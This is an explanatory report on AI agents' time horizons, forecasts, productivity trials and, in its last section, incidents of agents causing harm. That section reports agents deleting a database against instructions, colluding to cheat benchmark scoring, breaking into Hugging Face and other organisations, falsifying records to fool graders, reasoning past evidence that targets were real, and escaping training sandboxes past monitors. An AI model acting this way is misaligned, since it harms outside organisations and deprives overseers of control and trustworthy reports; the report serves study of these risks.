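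The fit is much worse for Opus 4.5, whose 80% horizon was 27 minutes, not the 93 that a constant failure rate predicts. Ord suggests one reason in his paper. Some tasks may be harder than others per minute, and a mixture of failure rates gives a flatter curve than any single rate. For example, if a quarter of the tasks have a half-life of 16 minutes and the rest have one of a little over eight hours, success is 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes, as METR measured, even though every task follows Ord's rule exactly. For anyone who needs 99% reliability, a single half-life of 289 minutes would give a horizon of about four minutes, but this mixture gives less than one.

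Part of the mismatch may also come from how the curve was fitted. METR found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Applying both corrections in full to Opus 4.5, which is generous, would give a 50% horizon of 188 minutes and an 80% horizon of 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, near Ord's 0.322. So the measured 80% horizon of 27 minutes doesn't rule out a constant failure rate for each kind of task, but it is a good reason not to calculate high-reliability horizons from the 50% figure.

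Other data don't show which curve is right. METR found that a more flexible version of Ord's curve predicted left-out tasks about as well as METR's own curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared exponential decay with METR's curve on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and found that the two curves gave almost identical rankings of the AI models.

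Human performance, at least, seems to fall off more slowly than Ord's rule predicts as tasks get longer. METR's engineers succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though a mix of strong and weak engineers would produce the same pattern.

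### Forecasts of the horizon itself

A measure with all these faults could still be useful if it predicts new results. The original METR paper extended its long-run trend and forecast a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. The horizon has grown as predicted, but faster. By November 2026 METR had measured about 40 hours, or one working week. Two more doublings would reach a month, and at the latest rate of one every 3.6 months, that would happen in mid-2027, years earlier than the paper forecast.

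Ryan Greenblatt published his forecast in August 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. He had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by then, but GPT-5 fell well short. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. Applied to METR's later figure of 214 minutes for GPT-5, that rate gives about 24 hours by late November 2026, whereas METR found about 40. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach two weeks in spring 2027.

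In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who joined METR soon afterwards, predicted the longest horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of a value too long for METR to measure precisely, probably around 40 hours or more. The long-run trend alone implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her estimate in case the recent acceleration was real.

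Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, but of METR's 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

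November's result was near the top of her January range and well below her March guess. At METR's latest doubling time, 40 hours in late November would grow to only a little over 50 by the end of December. The comparison is imperfect, because METR had changed its tasks, and one of its three values for GPT-5.6 Sol was already above 270 hours. Still, she seems to have been too cautious in January and to have overcorrected in March on the evidence of one model.

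In March Cotra also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful for such long tasks. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, but a month-long project usually consists of shorter pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces, some might manage the others and keep projects of any size going. She thought this probably wouldn't work fully, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

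### Forecasts of effects in the world

Anyone who uses a horizon of a week to forecast what will happen to companies, jobs or research has to add assumptions. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It gives many checkable figures for AI progress from 2025 through 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that progress on those figures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, something the scenario expected two years after publication would take about three.

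The results behind the average vary widely. A reply on Second Thoughts, apparently from one of the forecasters, says that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario and their valuations were about on track. The worst result was for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the people who develop it, which had moved at about 17% of the predicted pace. Uplift is also the effect that would matter most for a rapid acceleration. The reply attributes most of the shortfall to a revised estimate of the starting point. AI Futures Project members explained that they had set their figure for early 2025 too high, before METR published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI.

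Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were wrong in a similar way. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in the survey she had answered, and Epoch AI found that forecasters as a group also overestimated benchmark progress that year. But she underestimated revenue. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $17 billion in December 2025, and it reached $30.5 billion. Some of that error may come from a 2024 baseline that was too low. For the end of 2026, she predicted revenue of $110 billion and gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do nearly all AI research and development by itself.

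At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the start of 2029. He cut this to 15% in August, then raised it to just under 30% for nearly the same date in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Several new models had beaten his expectations, and he had seen agents complete software projects that would take a person months.

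His explanation also shows that a single horizon is a poor summary of an agent's ability across different kinds of task. On large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, an agent can write its own tests and use them to keep improving its work. Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon on such tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's set, though he had expected it to be only four times as long. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, he thought it was a half to a third as long as on METR's set. In two of his own trials, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, but the code was of low quality and the agents sometimes tried to stop too early. He expected agents' ability on the large, easily checked software tasks alone to speed up AI research only moderately, because most of that research needs costly experiments or good judgement.

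METR's January list of limitations shows how much such forecasts depend on their assumptions. The AI Futures Project's model includes a number for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and there is little data to estimate it from. Changing that number alone can move the forecast date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. In 2026 the project added estimates of revenue and uplift to its model, so its dates no longer depend on the time horizon alone.

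## How well do agents do at real work?

AI agents greatly increase the amount of code people produce, but finished work has increased much less. In 2025 a skilled person usually had to check and repair an agent's work, and agents failed at nearly all freelance projects outside ordinary programming. By late 2026 agents were completing large coding projects and, inside AI companies, many of the research staff's shorter tasks.

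### METR's trials with developers

The best-known experiment on AI in everyday programming found that AI slowed developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, studied 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks their projects needed, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

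Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and reading and discarding the rest took time.

The developers in the trial knew their projects extremely well, which left an AI assistant little to add, and they used the tools of early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about newcomers to a project or about later agents. The error in the developers' own estimates matters more widely, because many later claims about productivity rely on people's own estimates of how much faster they work.

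METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models probably do speed developers up, and by more than the raw data suggest. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to work without it. For example, if AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the others, but the developer keeps the first five out, the trial will show no benefit.

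Developers had also changed how they worked. A developer who runs three agents side by side may finish three tasks in an hour, but a study that times each task separately could record three hours of work. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is looking for other methods. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, doubts that anyone can still run a good controlled experiment, since nearly every developer uses AI. He adds that timing individual open-source contributors would reveal little about teams in large organisations anyway.

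### Work that a client or maintainer would accept

Code written by an agent can pass every test and still need work before it is usable. In August 2025 METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from projects in its first developer trial. The agent's code passed the human developers' tests about 38% of the time, but METR judged that none of it was ready to use as it stood. Common problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code. Repairing the versions that passed would have taken a person an average of 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original tasks took. Using the agent can therefore still save time, but only if its code passes the tests often enough.

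In March 2026 METR ran a larger check with four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, and METR found that maintainers would reject about half of those that passed the tests. Reviewers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, and METR's estimate of about half accounts for this.

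A model that scored 80% on the benchmark might therefore have produced acceptable work on only about 40% of the problems. But the agents could not respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human contributor would, and some of the rejected code might have needed only one more round of changes.

The *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested agents on 240 paid freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations, video games and data analysis. The projects took the original freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human judges compared each result with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%). Claude Opus 4.5 later succeeded on nine (3.75%).

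The index gives no partial credit, and much of the work is visual, which suits agents less well than coding does. These scores are for agents released in 2025 and shouldn't be applied to those of late 2026, but they are strong evidence that the 2025 agents could not replace remote workers in general.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Studies that measure how much code developers produce have found much larger gains than METR's trials did. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that 802 developers produced 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, and can range from a corrected spelling mistake to months of work. If people with agents split their work into smaller changes, or propose more changes that others reject, the count rises faster than the value of the work.

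In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, the amount of coding per release more than doubled. Some of the extra coding may have made the releases better. But someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes and make sure they work together, and faster coding may leave more code waiting for that person.

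Narayanan thinks software firms are a useful precedent for other work. He notes that many of them now use AI to write almost all their code and ship moderately faster, but it remains unclear whether their users are better off. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to delegate because it is hard to specify.

Some individual projects have been much faster. Agents ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, to another programming language in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The port came to 535,496 lines, or almost 49,000 a day, far more than one person could write or carefully read. Google reports similar work with its Gemini 4 Argon model. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*, agents are helping it move projects of more than 800,000 lines from the languages C and C++ to Rust.

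A port suits agents unusually well. The old program already defines what the new one should do, and its tests can check each part, so there is little left to decide about what to build. Most software projects don't start with a working copy of the finished product. Anthropic owns Bun and sells the Claude agents, so it benefits if the port looks successful, although the size of the port is easy to verify. The long-term quality of the code will only become clear as people maintain it.

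### What OpenAI and Google record

AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do on tasks their own staff give them. These records avoid the main weakness of benchmarks, because somebody actually wanted the tasks done. But they are selective, since the companies choose what to publish and the staff choose what to delegate.

For its September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI agent to review past agent sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and look for evidence that the work had succeeded. OpenAI excluded cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also claimed in the report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled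 researcher a few days. That claim is consistent with the session data only if the system often gets human help.

The November report counts tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI estimates that the success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October on tasks of four to eight hours, and doubled from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. Results varied greatly by type of work. The table covers both broad categories and specific jobs, and includes figures from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

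| Work at OpenAI | Completed by agents alone (%) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
| Answering technical questions | 72 |
| Communication | 69 |
| Analysis | 58 |
| Building research infrastructure | 43 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29 |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25 |

Writing code for complex systems ranks near the bottom, despite coding agents' success on benchmarks. A mistake in such code can depend on interactions among many machines, so a short test may not reveal it. TechRadar reports that seemingly complete work sometimes contained errors that took people a lot of effort to correct.

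According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what people delegate. The success rate can rise without any change in the model if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of those tasks. If they delegate harder tasks instead, the rate understates the progress.

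The researchers clearly value the agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a 2024 model. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, so the dollar figure measures how much researchers use the agents more than what the work is worth. The researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

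Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though agents were automating some parts of it.

### Naam's 16 minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, technology writer Ramez Naam used these records to argue that time horizons from benchmarks badly mislead people about real work. He put the 80% time horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some failures may not be the agent's fault. For example, a researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or a tool may break.

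He compared these with the horizons that a benchmark would predict. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and in METR's data the 80% horizon doubles with about every five extra points. The predicted horizons were roughly nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times the real value, and six hours at Google, 41 times the real value. The original *AI 2027* scenario's prediction was too high by a factor of more than 100.

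OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Take the tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and those of four to eight hours as 5.7, the geometric middle of each range. In October the odds of success were 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 for the shorter group and 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 for the longer one. The formula behind METR's curve makes the odds fall by a factor of 2<sup>*k*</sup> each time the length doubles, so

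2<sup>*k*</sup> = 0.85 / 0.54, which gives *k* ≈ 0.66

The rest of the curve follows, and the same steps work for March:

| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | *k* | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 1.0 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 0.66 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since this calculation doesn't adjust for faulty tasks and extrapolates from two points to much shorter tasks. But the calculation supports his claim that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown slowly. By this estimate, the 50% horizon multiplied by 2.6 between March and October, while the 80% horizon rose by less than a third. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The differences in the table of OpenAI's work suggest why. If agents usually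 fail at a fifth of short tasks because of the kind of work involved, progress on the other tasks can't raise the overall success rate much above 80%.

Faulty tasks can't explain a 33-fold gap. If one task in ten were impossible for anyone, removing those tasks would raise the October estimate only from 16 minutes to about 26.

Who is timed matters more. METR timed skilled people who were new to a project, while OpenAI estimates how long the work would take a researcher like its own. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the system may be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applies, a 16-minute task at OpenAI would take METR's testers 160 minutes, and the benchmark's prediction would be too high by a factor of about three. At METR's latest doubling time, that is a lag of around six months.

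Naam considers the remaining discrepancy serious and calls METR's charts "wrong" as descriptions of the real world. That is too strong, because much of the gap may come from differences in who was timed. But his figure is a better guide than the benchmark's to how long an expert can leave an agent alone and depend on the result. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's chart approvingly as a warning against extrapolating benchmark trends. The AI 2027 forecasters had expected real work to lag behind benchmarks, though Naam's estimate of the gap is larger than a simple adjustment for experts' speed would give.

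### METR's study of Anthropic

If agents speed up AI research, models should improve faster. To check for this at Anthropic, METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

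The estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later growth look too steep. Another is that Anthropic adapts its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

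METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the contributions simply add together, Anthropic would have been improving at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had contributed a lot in late 2025.

Naam reports a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't show how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. Naam adds that Anthropic had been behind and was partly catching up. According to the same Russian article on OpenAI's November report, OpenAI's leading models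 had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch measures since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, at a company whose researchers also use agents heavily, although this compares OpenAI with the industry and not with its own past.

Outsiders can't resolve the dispute from the public report, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was still allowed to state its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.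 That may be a good reason to withhold the details, but without them readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

The public evidence has other weaknesses. Anthropic staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR's first developer trial is a good reason to distrust such self-reports, and in May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. The staff's figure could still be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace, if they gained twelvefold on 55% of their work and nothing on the rest. But it is at least as likely that they overestimated their own productivity.

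Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) calculated that this implies at least a doubling of researchers' effective output, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption is doubtful for code written by agents, which may be wordier than a person's.

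An experiment on agents working alone found much smaller gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR had several models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers publicly compete. METR allowed up to $10,000 per run. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively. People typically spent around $2,500 of labour on each 1% improvement. The models started from a version that people had already improved many times, so easy gains were scarce, and METR did not test the stronger models released later. The result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that most of the acceleration came from AI helping researchers and little from AI working by itself.

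### What "capable" meant in 2025

In 2025, a skilled user could give an agent a limited coding task, check the result and come out ahead often enough to make it worthwhile, but an employer could not hand over a whole job. The developers in METR's second trial who wouldn't give up AI are good evidence that agents were useful, and the *Remote Labor Index* is good evidence of their limits.

Agents also improved a good deal during 2025. In August, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research saw progress somewhat faster than the historical rate but no very large jumps. The following January, Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as a turning point, after which agents could take on much harder coding problems. Those models came out in the last weeks of 2025, so people used weaker agents for most of the year.

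In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Reflections* that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Software developers did start giving agents real work, but there is much less evidence that agents materially changed what companies produced. METR's second trial did not establish a clear speed-up, and even in 2026 releases rose far less than coding did. Altman wrote only that this "may" happen, so his prediction is hard to prove wrong, but it was premature as a description of companies in 2025.

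That same month, Gary Marcus predicted that agents would be hyped endlessly in 2025 but remain far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses. He was right about reliability. Half of the benchmark solutions that passed their tests weren't good enough to merge, and Claude Opus 4.5, one of the year's best models, had an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. But his exception mattered more than he suggested. Programming is narrow only in that a computer can check much of the work. It employs millions of people, and AI companies depend on it to build their next models.

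## Have autonomous agents done the harm that was warned of?

Agents have done some of this harm, on a limited scale. By the end of 2026 they had deleted a user's data, done much of the work in real cyberattacks, and broken into organisations that nobody had asked them to target. No agent is known to have copied itself out of its operator's control and kept itself running. Claim C, the 2023 warning that agents would exceed their authority, spread between computers or be used in attacks, covers events with very different causes. For example, a deleted database may show only that an agent was careless, while a criminal's agent may be doing exactly what it was told.

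### An accident in ordinary use

The best-known accident happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had told it to change nothing without his permission. On the ninth day it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him that the data was unrecoverable, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and promised to keep test and live databases separate.

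The lasting damage was small, and a careless contractor with the same access could have done the same. The case fits what sceptics expected in 2023, that companies would sell systems that didn't work, at least as well as it fits the warnings. But it also shows the risk of giving an agent more access than its user intends it to use. Only a written instruction protected the database, and the agent didn't follow it. Companies have little reason to publicise such accidents, so nobody knows how common they are.

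### Attackers who use agents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic had noticed the spying in September and banned the accounts. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

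Security researchers disputed how much this proved. Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would have let other defenders check its account. It also had to correct the report's claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands of requests, often several per second. The percentage measures effort rather than skill, and people who choose the targets, build the scaffold and approve each stage may do a tenth of the work but supply most of the judgement. Anthropic itself said Claude had exaggerated its findings and invented login details that didn't work, much as AutoGPT had invented results.

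By late 2026, the evidence no longer came from only one company. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes a campaign that the security firm GreyNoise reported in September. Attackers used AI to break into at least 440 installations of a print-management program, belonging to 395 organisations in 48 countries. At one American high school, an attacker had administrator rights over the network seven minutes after getting in. The attackers didn't get that far at most of the victims, and an ordinary firewall stopped one attempt.

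Another attacker's agent spent two weeks in late October and early November trying to break into the AI company Perplexity. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), it ran almost entirely on its own and at one point sent 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, but it failed. The same operation reportedly obtained cloud credentials at two other, unnamed companies. The agent was looking for credentials to two of the newest AI models, which would have let it run more AI at someone else's expense. This resembles part of what Shevlane and colleagues called self-proliferation in 2023, except that a person had set the goal.

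These attacks were faster than earlier ones but otherwise not very new. CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, found that criminals using agents needed only a few hours to do damage that used to take days. *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* (Aryan) reports that the agency considered the weaknesses conventional, such as passwords left in public code. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a similarly fast intrusion through third-party software, regardless of who was running those agents. Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an agent allegedly logged in, found a flaw and reached personal data, according to *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026).

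### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case of agents exceeding their authority began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym. In this benchmark, each agent must break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

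METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened after OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

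Many of these agents had tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a universal way of cheating in only four hours. They could produce the right flag for any task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that they broke into another company, Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never set up a check on how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

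Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and obtained passwords and some internal data. They went from access to one server to administrator access in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

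Fortune (2026) reported that month that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's reading of about 1,300 transcripts contradicts the first claim, because agents described the attack in their reasoning as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

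The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, which could make such incidents harder to investigate. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors rely on, but this is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both found that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scoring, not people. METR had six days on site and used AI agents to read most of the material, so it may have missed more skilful attempts.

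OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. Its agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test where agents were doing this, and the staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed a shared system, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, but a day later the agents had a new way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies several missed warnings in OpenAI's own report.

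### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Each model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access and asked to break into a fictional target. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests had left the internet connection open.

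In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

| Model | What it did | Known damage | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target | Reached several hundred rows of live data, downloaded user data and deleted records | Continued |
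| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access | Eventually stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Judged no more severe than the others | Not yet studied in depth |

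In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had apparently believed that the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly.

Experiments by Anthropic's researchers support the change of mind. They restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and edited what it saw. Clearer signs of a real target made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Even the internal model's decision to stop may have been luck,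 because it usually continued when the researchers reran it.

In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took similar actions about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the results may not carry over to real targets.

### Organisations that had not noticed

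In September OpenAI apologised to Australia because its agents had accessed four government websites. One was a portal for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. An agent got past the portal's access controls and opened non-public files, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). The agents also wrote files inside the Medicare system, but OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached anyone's medical or criminal records.

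The Indian cases exposed more sensitive information. On 15 October CERT-In announced that AI companies had admitted that, during research and testing, their agents read personal data and confidential records at several Indian organisations. A government official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that the damage was relatively limited (*IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*). None of the organisations had detected the access. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

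Hugging Face is therefore unusual among the victims in having caught the agents itself. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* points out that governments depend on AI companies to report these breaches voluntarily. There have probably been more breaches than are known, and a company that searches its records thoroughly may look worse than one that doesn't.

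### The training pauses

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it later paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. It also mentions another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In this case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

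OpenAI stopped all use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack on 25 July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the pause with agents' activity on government websites.

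The second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved its training environments offline and had teams of agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said agents had found no route they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

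That assurance doesn't rule out a route that is difficult to exploit. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

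### Copying and survival

Agents have become much better at the separate skills they would need to copy themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute tests these skills in simplified, controlled settings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives the best models' success rate as under 5% in 2023 and over 60% in 2025. The institute considered any attempt unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had not seen a model try to copy itself spontaneously.

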